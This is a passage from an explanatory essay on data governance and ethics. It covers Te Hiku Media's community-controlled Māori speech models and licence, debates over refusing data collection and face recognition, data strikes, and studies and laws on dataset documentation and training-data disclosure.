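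Te Hiku first asked elders to come in and read phrases aloud, but it needed far more speech than they could provide, so it ran a public campaign. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases in ten days, producing more than 300 hours of speech. Because everyone read from a prepared text, each recording came with a transcript to serve as its label.

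Duncan, Leoni and colleagues report in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* that Te Hiku's first speech recognition model used nearly 400 hours of labelled speech. Te Hiku later expanded the training data to about 5,000 hours and added New Zealand English, because Māori speakers often switch between the two languages. The model's word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. NVIDIA, whose chips and software Te Hiku uses, puts the model's accuracy at 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes the two languages.

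The team does not rely on the error rate alone. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version that made fewer errors overall but misspelled some words as northern speakers pronounce them. Native speakers in the region often pronounce "wh" as "h", so "whakamua" (forward) sounds like "hakamua". Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, but the new one wrote "haka mua", which makes no sense. The engineers suspected that training on 930 extra hours of English had led the model to write "h" for that sound every time.

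The station's language specialists refused to release the model until the engineers fixed this mistake. The engineers added about 90 hours of speech from around the country and more than 500 hours of artificial recordings that switch between languages. The problem largely disappeared, and the error rate fell further. A company seeking the lowest average error might have released the faulty version, since the mistake affected mainly one region, but this station was owned by that region's tribes.

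### CARE and FAIR applied to one dataset

*The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) sets out four principles to accompany the FAIR principles, which do not mention the people in a dataset. Collective benefit means that Indigenous peoples should gain from data about them. Authority to control means that they decide, through their own institutions, who may collect and use the data. Responsibility means that people who work with the data must show how their work supports the community and help it develop its own skills. Ethics means putting the community's rights and wellbeing first at every stage, including later uses that nobody planned.

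Carroll and colleagues want people who hold Indigenous data to "Be FAIR and CARE". Te Taumata, the test set Te Hiku created to measure its models, is an example of how hard this can be. It contains 4,835 sentences from 37 speakers.

| Principle | How it applies to Te Taumata |
|---|---|
| Findable | A published paper describes the dataset, so researchers know it exists |
| Accessible | Nobody can download it, and researchers have to contact Te Hiku |
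| Interoperable | Written guidelines keep the spelling and sentence breaks consistent |
| Reusable | Outsiders need Te Hiku's agreement to reuse it |
| Collective benefit | Te Hiku uses it to improve captions and transcripts, which speakers had asked for |
| Authority to control | A station owned by five tribes decides who may use it |
| Responsibility | Language experts from the station check the transcripts and the models' output |
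| Ethics | Te Hiku keeps the recordings private to protect the community's sovereignty |

FAIR does not strictly require open data. A dataset can be accessible if people know how to request it and on what terms. The conflict with community control is over whether outsiders can check results. Te Hiku made both the model and the test set, Te Taumata, and the test recordings came largely from its own archive. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that these recordings favour the northern dialect, so the model may do worse on other dialects. Outsiders cannot use Te Taumata to measure this without Te Hiku's help.

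Te Hiku could run other people's models on the test set and publish only the scores, which would allow some checking without giving up the recordings. Keeping a test set private also prevents developers from training on it by accident.

The public alternative, FLEURS, is a test set that covers about 100 languages. It has only four Māori speakers, two of whom pronounce the language poorly, according to Duncan and colleagues. Its sentences are translations from Wikipedia, and one uses "taumaha", which means physically or emotionally heavy, to describe heavy traffic. As Te Hiku's model got better at transcribing native speakers, it got worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues blame FLEURS because it has no native speakers, but the model may also have become more specialised.

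Consent under CARE also differs from consent in most research ethics. The four native speakers in Te Taumata were born before 1930, and the archive began as radio interviews, so the speakers may never have considered speech recognition. Te Hiku relies on its role as guardian and on the trust of the speakers' communities. This is a reasonable basis for a use the elders' families support, though it differs from asking the speakers themselves.

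### The Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku describes itself as the kaitiaki of the recordings, a word close in meaning to "guardian", and does not claim to own them. Its Kaitiakitanga licences set conditions for using its data and tools. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the service that lets other programs use its language models. Te Hiku remains guardian of the service, while anyone who submits recordings remains their guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use them to improve the service.

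Users must sign a binding agreement. According to Kukutai, it forbids using the service to conduct surveillance or tracking, build collections of Māori text or speech, mine Māori data, or do anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty.

The licence also explains why Te Hiku does not make everything open. Most Māori and other Indigenous people lack the money and equipment to benefit from public data and tools, so people who already have those resources would gain most. This is a serious objection to open data, but the ban on building Māori collections also applies to Māori developers, who need Te Hiku's approval to use its service for that purpose. *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* promises to give priority to Indigenous communities, though Te Hiku's team is too small to answer every request.

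Other organisations have accepted similar conditions. A New Zealand government lab uses the licence by default for Māori cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. RNZ, the public broadcaster, agreed to supply old recordings for Te Hiku's tools, as it reported in *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024). The conditions ruled out making money from access to the recordings or reusing them in ways the parties had not agreed to.

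### OpenAI's use of Māori speech

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Chandran (2023) reports in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that the audio included 1,381 hours of Māori. Some of those hours may have been in another language. OpenAI acknowledged in its Whisper paper that most of the audio its software had labelled as Welsh in one part of the dataset was actually English.

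Four members of Te Hiku's team objected to Whisper's release in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They compared the muted reaction to Whisper with the loud complaints about image generators that copied artists' work. They asked where OpenAI had got its Indigenous data and "who gave them the right to create a derived work" (quoted in Willison, 2023, *8th February 2023*). An opt-out would not answer this objection, because it assumes permission until somebody refuses.

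In *Māori language governance & removal*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called mmitchell proposed that OpenAI consult Māori and retrain Whisper without their language. Someone pointed out in reply that the request was on the page of an English-only version. The next large version of Whisper, which OpenAI released in November 2023, still transcribed Māori.

Defenders of scraping could reply that Whisper is free and gives speakers of a small language a tool that no company had a commercial reason to build. Many Māori speakers may find it useful. Te Hiku responds partly that a model that makes beginners' mistakes can spread them to learners. Better general models weaken this argument about quality but not the one about authority, because the developer of even a perfect transcription model would still have used the recordings without asking.

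Te Hiku's licence binds only those who agree to it, so it cannot stop a company from scraping Māori speech from a video site. Copyright might help the owner of a recording, but it does not give a people rights over their language. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy.

Digital labels, which let Indigenous communities state conditions for the use of their material, also depend on museums and researchers choosing to comply. The Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America, have attached such labels to 1890 wax cylinder recordings in the Library of Congress. The labels have no legal force, and web scraping can discard them.

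Te Hiku therefore protects its recordings mainly by keeping them on its own platform and giving outsiders access to a service instead of the data. Kukutai thinks the best defence may be Māori communities themselves, and sees today's voluntary tools as preparation for stronger collective action.

### A synthetic voice and its guardians in 2026

The dispute continued into 2026. At the Indigenous Tech Summit in November, the technologist Amber Craig compared AI companies' behaviour to the Doctrine of Discovery, under which European powers claimed Indigenous lands. Hill (2026) reports in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* that Craig wants Māori data to stay in Māori hands, with people looking after it instead of owning it.

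A University of Waikato project has tried to do this with a synthetic voice. Te Taka Keegan and colleagues used less than eight hours of recordings from a speaker named Katipa, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). Their model has an error rate of 6.78%, which is not comparable with Te Hiku's figure because their model produces speech and Te Hiku's transcribes it.

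Keegan has not released the model. He is discussing its future with the three tribes Katipa belongs to, and believes that guardianship "needs to sit with them", not with the university. This is an easier case than a speech recogniser trained on thousands of people's voices, because the speaker is known.

### Data cooperatives

Communities without a shared ancestry can also govern data together. In another chapter of the book edited by Daly and colleagues, Chih-hsing Ho and Tyng-Ruey Chuang propose communal data sharing, in which people pool their data and govern it jointly. One way to organise this is through a data cooperative owned by its members.

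MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, applies community control to health data. Anyone can open an account, store medical records or readings from a phone there, and choose which research projects may use them. Account holders can also join the cooperative and vote on how to run it. MIDATA does not pay account holders for their data, and it puts any profit back into its services and research. Account holders therefore benefit mainly from the research, which may also help people who never joined.

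A data cooperative has authority over data because its members chose to join, while Indigenous data sovereignty bases that authority on belonging to a people and extends it to data that governments and companies already hold. A cooperative is easier to defend to someone who values individual choice, because members can leave. But it has no authority over data from people who haven't joined, and its volunteers' records could be as unrepresentative as the vaccination surveys.

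### Who speaks for a community, and who pays

A tribe is often only one of several groups with a claim to the same data. *Hapū data sovereignty* (Clark, Kukutai and colleagues, 2025) offers advice to hapū (groups of related families within a tribe) that want to control their own data, especially genealogies. Te Hiku answers to five northern tribes, but people from across New Zealand contributed speech to its campaign. Supporters reply that guardianship can exist at several levels. One of the digital labels lets several communities record their rights in the same material, but it does not settle which community prevails if they disagree.

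Members can also disagree with their own community. A Māori podcaster might be happy for OpenAI to train on her programme, and a Havasupai patient might want to take part in genetics research. Supporters of community control argue that a language or a genealogy is a shared inheritance, so no one person can give it away. This argument is convincing for a genealogy, which contains other people's ancestors, but much less so for a podcast.

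Requiring permission from both the individual and the community would protect people from outsiders misusing their data, but it would also let either side block research that the other wants. Secrecy can also harm a community. In its 2022 account, Te Hiku warns that groups sometimes protect knowledge so closely that their own people cannot learn it.

Community control is expensive. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, a presentation by Te Hiku's chief technology officer (Mahelona, 2022), lists $15 million in funding, without specifying the currency. Much of Te Hiku's work has depended on government grants, which a later government could cut. The Waikato voice model needed far less data, but it runs on computing power that a Wellington company has donated for only a year.

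Te Hiku can make this work easier for other communities by sharing its methods. NVIDIA reports that Native Hawaiians and the Mohawk people in Canada have started similar projects. Many communities would have to record their speakers first, because few of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have a radio archive like Te Hiku's.

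## The case for refusing to collect data or build systems

The Havasupai banned genetics research rather than setting conditions on it. Some scholars and activists want the same option to refuse data collection and AI systems generally. They think most proposals for better data come too late, after someone has decided to build the system.

In 2019, ten scholars began drafting the *Feminist Data Manifest-No* at a University of Michigan workshop (Cifor, Garcia and colleagues, 2019). It pairs ten refusals with ten commitments. For example, the scholars refuse to let anyone use data about people indefinitely, and commit to retiring data that no longer serve the people they describe. They also refuse research "about minoritized people" and commit to working with and for those people, with their consent.

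Police face recognition is a useful test of the case for refusal. The software compares a picture, such as a frame from a shop's camera, with a database of known faces. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in *Gender Shades* (2018) that commercial programs for guessing gender from a face were wrong about up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Such findings led to calls for a global moratorium on face recognition, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI for good can cause human rights harms without appropriate safeguards* (2019). A reformer might instead add more darker-skinned faces to the training data.

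### Harm that better data cannot remove

Even if the new photographs made the software recognise everyone equally well, police could still use it to identify everyone at a lawful protest. The more accurate the software was, the more protesters it would expose.

Even a system that is equally accurate for Black and White people can harm one group more than the other. A police force might search for 4,000 Black people and 1,000 White people a year. If 5% of the searches for Black people and 1% of the searches for White people produced a false match, there would be 200 false matches for Black people and 10 for White people. Better data might lower the rate for Black people to 1% as well, which would prevent 160 false matches. That is a strong argument for improving the dataset. But searches for Black people would still produce four times as many false matches, because police search for them four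 times as often.

Chelsea Barabas, a researcher who has worked on American criminal justice data, applies this reasoning to predictive tools. She argues in *Beyond Bias* that correcting narrow kinds of bias misses the larger question of whether the tools reinforce punitive practices.

*No Data About Us Without Us* (Barabas and Okoh, 2025) describes a 14-year-old in Texas who was arrested at school in September 2024 after joking on social media. The authorities treated the joke as a "terroristic threat", and he had spent three days in juvenile detention before his family reached an advocate. Inaccurate data had little to do with the case, since software that traced the joke to him would have been accurate.

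This argument depends on what people use a system for. Many people who object to identifying protesters would accept identifying a murderer, and the same face recognition software can do both. Someone who wants to ban it has to show that the harmful uses outweigh the useful ones, or that rules cannot prevent the harmful ones. Events in New Orleans are some evidence that rules can fail. A city ordinance limited police to searching for specific suspects in violent crimes, but *The Washington Post* reported in May 2025 that officers had been receiving automatic alerts from a private network of face recognition cameras. The police chief had paused the alerts that April.

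### Making a harmful system more effective

Better data can also make a system more effective against the people it harms. If the extra photographs raised the share of correct matches from 70% to 95%, the imagined police force would identify 3,800 of the 4,000 Black people instead of 2,800. Whether it is good to identify those 1,000 additional people depends on why police were looking for them.

Gathering the photographs can itself do harm. In 2019, contractors working for Google collected images of faces to make the face unlock feature on its phones work more fairly. The *New York Daily News* reported that they sought out people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, offered them $5 gift cards, and misled some about the purpose. The people they approached were poorly placed to refuse. Google later suspended the work.

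Barabas (2022), in *Refusal in Data Ethics*, gives an example from American prisons during the Covid-19 pandemic. LEO Technologies sold software that transcribed prisoners' phone calls and searched them for keywords, and claimed it could help staff find people who were ill. After a search for "coughing", the company reported a prisoner who had supposedly said that inmates would cough on guards. More accurate transcripts would have improved the surveillance without providing any more tests or treatment.

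Barabas once tried to improve such systems. In 2016 her team planned a tool to check the accuracy and bias of pretrial risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial. Community organisers declined to help design it. They argued that the main problem was how readily judges jailed people, and that the team could use the same court records to study the judges. The team then built a model that estimated the risk of a judge unlawfully detaining someone before trial.

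Refusing a study is harder to justify than redirecting one. Barabas's team also turned down a proposal to use court data to evaluate electronic monitoring of people awaiting trial. An earlier study had accounted for 122 variables, but not employment, housing or the strictness of the supervising officer. The team had good reason to decline, because the court data could not have answered the question properly. But researchers who refuse a study because they dislike its likely result lose a chance to find out whether they are wrong.

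### What "good" leaves undecided

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, argues in *"Good" Isn't Good Enough* that computer scientists who promote "social good" rarely discuss what good means. In *Data Science as Political Action* (Green, 2018), he notes that "data for good" includes projects that help hold police accountable and others that help police classify crimes. A centre at the University of Southern California presented one project as research on extremist groups such as ISIS, but the project's only publication used police data to classify gang crimes in Los Angeles.

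Companies benefit from this vagueness. VentureBeat's *No, AI is not for social good* (2019) points out that Facebook, Google and Microsoft market projects as good without explaining why, as if working on health or criminal justice were enough. A police force could announce that it had bought a "fair" face dataset, and so avoid a debate about whether it should have facial recognition software at all. Daly and her co-editors make a related criticism of AI ethics statements.

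Green compares the pursuit of small technical improvements to a greedy algorithm, which always takes the step that helps most right now. A walker who only goes uphill will reach the top of the nearest hill, but may never reach a higher mountain beyond the valley. Green therefore borrows the philosopher André Gorz's distinction between a "reformist reform", which improves a system on its own terms, and a "non-reformist reform", which starts from what people need and may replace the system.

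Green's main example is cash bail, which requires defendants to pay to stay out of jail before trial. Risk scores would change how judges choose whom to detain, whereas Green would end both cash bail and pretrial detention. He cites a national poll in which 46% of voters supported ending cash bail and 24% opposed it.

Leaving the nearest hill only helps if a higher one exists and people can get there, which the walker comparison leaves out. Critics of small reforms need evidence that these reforms block larger ones, and that defeating the small ones makes the larger ones more likely.

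### What happened after people refused

Green was right that a larger reform than pretrial risk scores was achievable, but rejecting the scores does not guarantee one, as happened in California. More than 100 advocacy groups opposed risk scores in July 2018, and the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long promoted them, stopped supporting them in February 2020. That November, California voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk scores, so the state kept cash bail. Illinois abolished cash bail in 2023, though judges there can still detain some defendants and consider risk scores.

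In St Paul, Minnesota, the mayor's office, the sheriff's office, the foster care agency and the school district planned to combine data about young people to produce risk scores. Teachers, students, parents and researchers organised against the plan, and the agencies dissolved it before anyone used the system. Yeshimabeit Milner, who founded the activist group Data for Black Lives and helped the campaign, describes it in a 2020 talk, *Abolish Big Data*. The case shows that refusal can succeed politically, but not whether it improved children's lives, because nobody can now measure how many the scores would have helped or harmed.

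Companies can also refuse, but their competitors may still supply the technology. In June 2020, after protests over the police murder of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product, and Microsoft said it would not sell such software to US police until a national law governed it. Police could still buy it from other companies, including Clearview AI, which had scraped billions of photographs from the web. A law that binds every supplier avoids this problem, but it also needs enforcement, as the New Orleans case shows.

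Refusal can also be difficult for individuals. The *Manifest-No* acknowledges that not everyone can safely opt out, and calls for "no" to be a real option in every online service. Zong and Matias (2024), in *Data Refusal from Below*, note that debates about refusal often take the viewpoint of designers and policymakers instead of the people whose data are collected. They compare acts of refusal by the autonomy, time, power and cost involved. An engineer who turns down a contract and a welfare applicant who withholds a form differ greatly on these measures.

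### Data strikes

Users may have more power if they act together. In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data to make a company's models perform worse. Unlike a boycott, a strike lets them keep using the service.

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated user strikes and boycotts with film ratings from the website MovieLens. One dataset had a million ratings from 6,040 people, and the other had 20 million ratings. Strikers deleted all their ratings and then used the site as guests, so it could only rank films for them by average rating. Boycotters deleted their ratings and left the site.

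The researchers measured what share of the films each person liked would have been among the system's recommendations, counting a rating of at least four stars as a like. If someone liked ten films in the test data, the program took the ten films it ranked highest among those the person had rated there and counted how many the person liked. With everyone's data, the smaller system found 77.4% of the liked films. A strike by 30% of users reduced this to 76.7%. A boycott by 30% reduced it to 53.9%, mostly because recommendations to absent users counted as zero.

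The strike did more damage than the first figure suggests, because ranking films by average rating would also have found about 76%. Personalisation added only 1.4 percentage points, and the strike removed half of that.

| Result of a strike by 30% of users | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of personalisation lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit lost by people who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

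In the larger system, strikes mostly hurt the strikers themselves. The remaining users' ratings still covered most tastes, and 77% of users would have had to strike to hurt non-strikers as much as in the smaller system.

Even a strike by 30% of users would be very large. Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* put 30% of Netflix subscribers at about 55 million. The service has since grown to more than 300 million subscribers, so the same share would now be over 90 million. Vincent and colleagues considered 30% realistic because surveys found that 28% to 35% of consumers had boycotted a product or bought one for political reasons, but far fewer people are likely to join any one campaign against a single company.

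A smaller group can still affect people with similar tastes. When half the women in the simulation went on strike, the service found 0.38% fewer films that the other women liked, compared with 0.09% fewer for men. This could push women towards a competitor, but the strike also harms the women who keep using the service more than it harms the men. Vincent and colleagues warn that a company could run the same simulation to find out which groups it can ignore without much harm to its business.

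The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Contesting Algorithmic Systems* notes that generative AI has increased calls for collective action, but language models look harder to damage by withholding text. Under the corrected scaling law, removing a random 30% of Chinchilla's training text would raise its loss only from about 1.974 to 1.984. The developer could undo much of that increase by training on some of the remaining text twice. Writers would also need a way to remove text that companies had already copied.

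Changing data may work better than withholding it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that small groups of users can influence a music recommender by altering their playlists in ways that fit normal use of the service.

### When missing data does harm

People who are missing from a dataset may get worse service. For example, a tool for diagnosing skin cancer could miss the disease in dark-skinned patients if its makers had few pictures of dark skin, and refusing to collect more would not help them. Pollicy's *Afro-Feminist Data Futures Manifesto* (2023) argues that data about gender help create better services.

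In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after face recognition software matched his driving licence photograph to an image of a shoplifter. A reformer could say that better data might have prevented the mistake, while an abolitionist could reply that there would have been no match without the software. The case for refusal is stronger when a system exists to watch or punish people than when it gives them something they want.

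Milner's own work shows why activists collect data. In Miami, she and a small team of mothers surveyed 300 women and families about giving birth at a public hospital. At the time, Black babies were three times as likely as White babies to die before their first birthday. By her account, the hospital had ignored complaints but could not deny the survey's findings, and it changed its practices within months. The survey was enough to persuade the hospital, but it may not have been good enough to measure how common each problem was.

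Milner says that abolishing big data is "not a call to end the use of all data". She wants to take control of data from a few powerful organisations and give it to the people who need it most, possibly through a data trust, whose trustees would have a legal duty to act in those people's interests. She also argues that big data practices began with the records slave owners kept of the people they enslaved. That history shows that careful records can serve a brutal system, but not whether a particular dataset is harmful today.

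Her position is close to that of the *Good Data* editors, who also want communities to control data and accept that good data can mean not acting. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022) also criticises data ethics for favouring technical fixes over questions about power. Green has moved towards the reformers from the other side. His new book, *Algorithmic Realism* (Green, 2026), is a practical guide for data scientists. In his slides, *Algorithmic Realism and Undone Science*, diagnosing the problem and planning reforms come before deciding whether data science has a role.

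Reformers and abolitionists both accept that some data should not be collected, and that the people affected should help decide which. They disagree more about institutions such as the police. Reformers think better rules and data can make these institutions safer, while abolitionists expect the institutions to use any improvement to extend their control.

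## Whether documenting and disclosing datasets changes practice

Many reformers ask the people who make a dataset to write down what is in it and how they made it, a more modest demand than refusal or community control. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply every component with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. Researchers, companies and lawmakers have since adopted the idea, so there is now some evidence on whether documentation changes how people collect or use data.

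### What a datasheet asks

A datasheet has seven groups of questions. Gebru and colleagues filled out their datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection that researchers at the University of Massachusetts released in 2007 for testing face recognition. The table gives one or two shortened questions from each group, with answers based on the ones they wrote.

| Group | Question | Answer for Labeled Faces in the Wild |
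|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did you create the dataset? | To test whether software can tell if two everyday photographs show the same person |
| Composition | What does it contain, and which groups of people? | 13,233 photographs of 5,749 named people, 77.5% of them male and 83.5% White |
| Collection | Did the people consent? | No. Software gathered the pictures from online news articles |
| Cleaning and labelling | How did you process the data? | A program found the faces, then a person removed its mistakes and took names from the captions |
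| Uses | Could anything about the data cause harm later? | "There is minimal risk for harm: the data was already public." |
| Distribution | How can others get it? | From the project's website |
| Maintenance | Is there a list of errors? | Yes, on the same website |

Anyone choosing a dataset can see from these answers that this one has few women and few people who are not White. In the full datasheet, Gebru and colleagues answered "Unknown" for ethical review and "No" for consent, but concluded that the risk was minimal because the pictures were public. A datasheet leaves that judgment to whoever fills it in. They wrote this one from published sources long after the dataset came out, so the questions could not have changed how anyone collected the pictures.

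"Datasheets for Datasets" asks dataset makers to read all its questions before collecting any data, and to answer them by hand at each stage. It opposes automating the answers because writing them is meant to make people think. When the researchers tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical ones if these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. After advice from lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations with questions about the relevant facts.

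### Other formats and how they are supposed to work

Other researchers proposed similar documents at about the same time. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman's data statements accompany language datasets and record who the speakers and annotators were, including their native languages and social backgrounds. The Dataset Nutrition Label, by Sarah Holland and colleagues, is a short standard summary modelled on food labels, with statistics and charts that software can produce. Google's data cards began as a lighter version of the datasheet.

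In *Lessons from Archives* (2020), Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru take the older practice of archiving as a model for collecting machine learning data. They point out that archivists usually adopt a written policy on what to collect and why before acquiring anything. Most machine learning teams instead take whatever data is easy to get and describe it afterwards. Archivists also have professional codes of ethics, and some archives let communities help choose and describe their own records.

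These proposals could change practice through reflection, informed choice or outside scrutiny. Datasheets rely heavily on reflection, since a dataset creator who has to answer "no" to a question about consent may decide to ask for it. Nutrition labels mostly support informed choice by letting developers compare datasets and avoid unsuitable ones. Outside scrutiny happens when journalists, regulators or the people in the data use the document to find faults and demand changes. A document may serve one of these purposes without serving the others. For example, a candid description of a dataset's flaws helps the next user even if writing it changed nothing about the data.

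### What dataset makers write down

The model-sharing site Hugging Face gives people who upload datasets a template called a dataset card. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a non-empty card, but these datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the datasets with cards, 86% of the 100 most downloaded had text in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

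Most people who download a dataset can read a fairly complete description of it. This does not show that good documentation attracts users, since people have more reason to describe a dataset that is already popular. Yang and colleagues trained a language model to predict a dataset's downloads from its card, and the predictions fell by 1.85% when they deleted the instructions for use. Real users might behave differently from the model's predictions.

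The cards are mostly technical. Among the 100 most downloaded, descriptions of the data and its structure took up about 70% of the text, and the section on social impact, bias and other limitations took up 2.1%. (The paper's discussion describes this as about 2% of cards having such a section, which contradicts its own counts.) Hugging Face's user research found that limitations were the hardest part to write. Five people rated 150 randomly chosen cards on a scale up to 5 and gave an average of 2.92 for describing the data but only 1.14 for guidance on using it.

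In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the documentation of 100 popular datasets for particular facts, taking 25 datasets each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine repository.

| Information on the download page | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have used the data for | 95% |
| Number of examples | 90% |
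| Licence and terms of use | 79% |
| Who paid for the dataset | 6% |
| Whether the people in it consented (38 datasets about people) | 5% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Analysis of possible effects on the people in it | 0% |

Rondina and colleagues found information about consent on the download pages of only two of the 38 datasets about people. They read only the download pages, so an accompanying article may contain more, but many people who download a dataset will never open the article.

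The design of each site's form made a large difference to what dataset makers documented. OpenML and UC Irvine gave a licence for every dataset in the sample, compared with 68% on Kaggle and 48% on Hugging Face. Nearly every Hugging Face page and every UC Irvine page linked to work that used the dataset, while no OpenML or Kaggle page did. Dataset makers apparently fill in a field when the form has one, so site owners could easily get more information by adding fields, though makers could just as easily fill them with empty phrases.

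Peer review has not solved the problem either. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, opened a track for datasets in 2021 that asks authors for documentation. In *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (2024), Eshta Bhardwaj and colleagues assessed 60 datasets from the track's first three years and found that authors still needed to write more about ethics, environmental impact and how they would manage the data.

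A possible reason comes from interviews by Amy Heger and colleagues (2022), who asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer datasheet questions about data they worked with. The practitioners usually improvised their documentation, and they found it hard to imagine what a stranger would need to know. They wanted to automate as much of the task as possible and did not connect the questions with the ethical problems they were meant to raise. The sample is small, but the findings cast some doubt on the idea that filling in a datasheet makes people reflect.

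Reading a datasheet may do more good than writing one. Karen Boyd (2021) gave 23 machine learning engineers a dataset with ethical problems deliberately included and asked them to think aloud while using it. The 11 who also had a datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12. The experiment was small, and the engineers may have been more careful because they knew a researcher was listening than they would be when working to a deadline.

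### How open the largest developers are

Most of these studies concern datasets that anyone can download. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose about their leading models, including the private data used to build them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, 20 of which concern data. A company earns points, for example, for naming its five largest sources of licensed data, explaining how it pays the workers who write training examples, or describing its data in enough detail for someone else to recreate it.

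The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025. Wan and colleagues replaced many of the indicators for 2025 and added new companies, so part of the fall may come from harder questions. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Amazon's by 2. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the topics on which companies revealed least.

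The rise in 2024 is the more useful evidence. That year the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Outside pressure can therefore get companies to publish more, but it did not keep working on all of them. For the 2025 edition, the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI.

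The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. These customers may ask where the data came from because they worry about their own legal liability, which would be a form of informed choice. This is a guess based on a few companies, and Amazon, which the index also counts as focused on businesses, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve openness on many of these topics, and suggest that governments consider intervening.

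### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's training data law, often called AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems available to people in the state, including free ones and those released as far back as 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reprints the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The law has no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state would probably enforce it through a general law against unfair competition.

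Companies have complied by describing their data in broad terms. OpenAI's summary groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives a starting date of around 2018. According to PYMNTS, early filings from OpenAI and Anthropic did not detail particular datasets. An illustrator might learn from them what kinds of sources a company used and when, but she could not check whether its model was trained on her drawings.

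Model Republic's commentary *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* argues that Anthropic's California disclosure fails to meet the spirit of the law. If AI also generated the disclosure, as the commentary claims, this was the kind of automation that Gebru and colleagues opposed, though a document written by software can still be accurate and useful.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued days before the law took effect. In the complaint, which Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes, the company described its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". It argued that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounted to taking its property, that the state was compelling it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and that the law was too vague to follow.

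In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. He found that xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough, and wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary. His example was someone who wants to know whether a model's training included certain medical data. But he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech grounds, partly because further evidence might show that summaries are of little use to consumers.

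xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers still have to post summaries. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, which leaves the constitutional questions open. California maintains that the law requires factual information that helps people choose between products. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from a free speech organisation at Columbia University, supports disclosure because it informs people as citizens as well as consumers.

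A vague summary is unlikely to reveal a trade secret, but it also does little for the consumers California's law is supposed to help. Someone who reads that OpenAI uses "public material" cannot tell whether this includes the medical data in Judge Bernal's example. If the state demands more detail, the summaries will become more useful, but xAI's trade-secret claim will also become stronger.

### The European Union's summaries

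The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. According to Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act*, the summary is meant to help people with a legitimate interest in the data, such as copyright holders and privacy watchdogs. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines.

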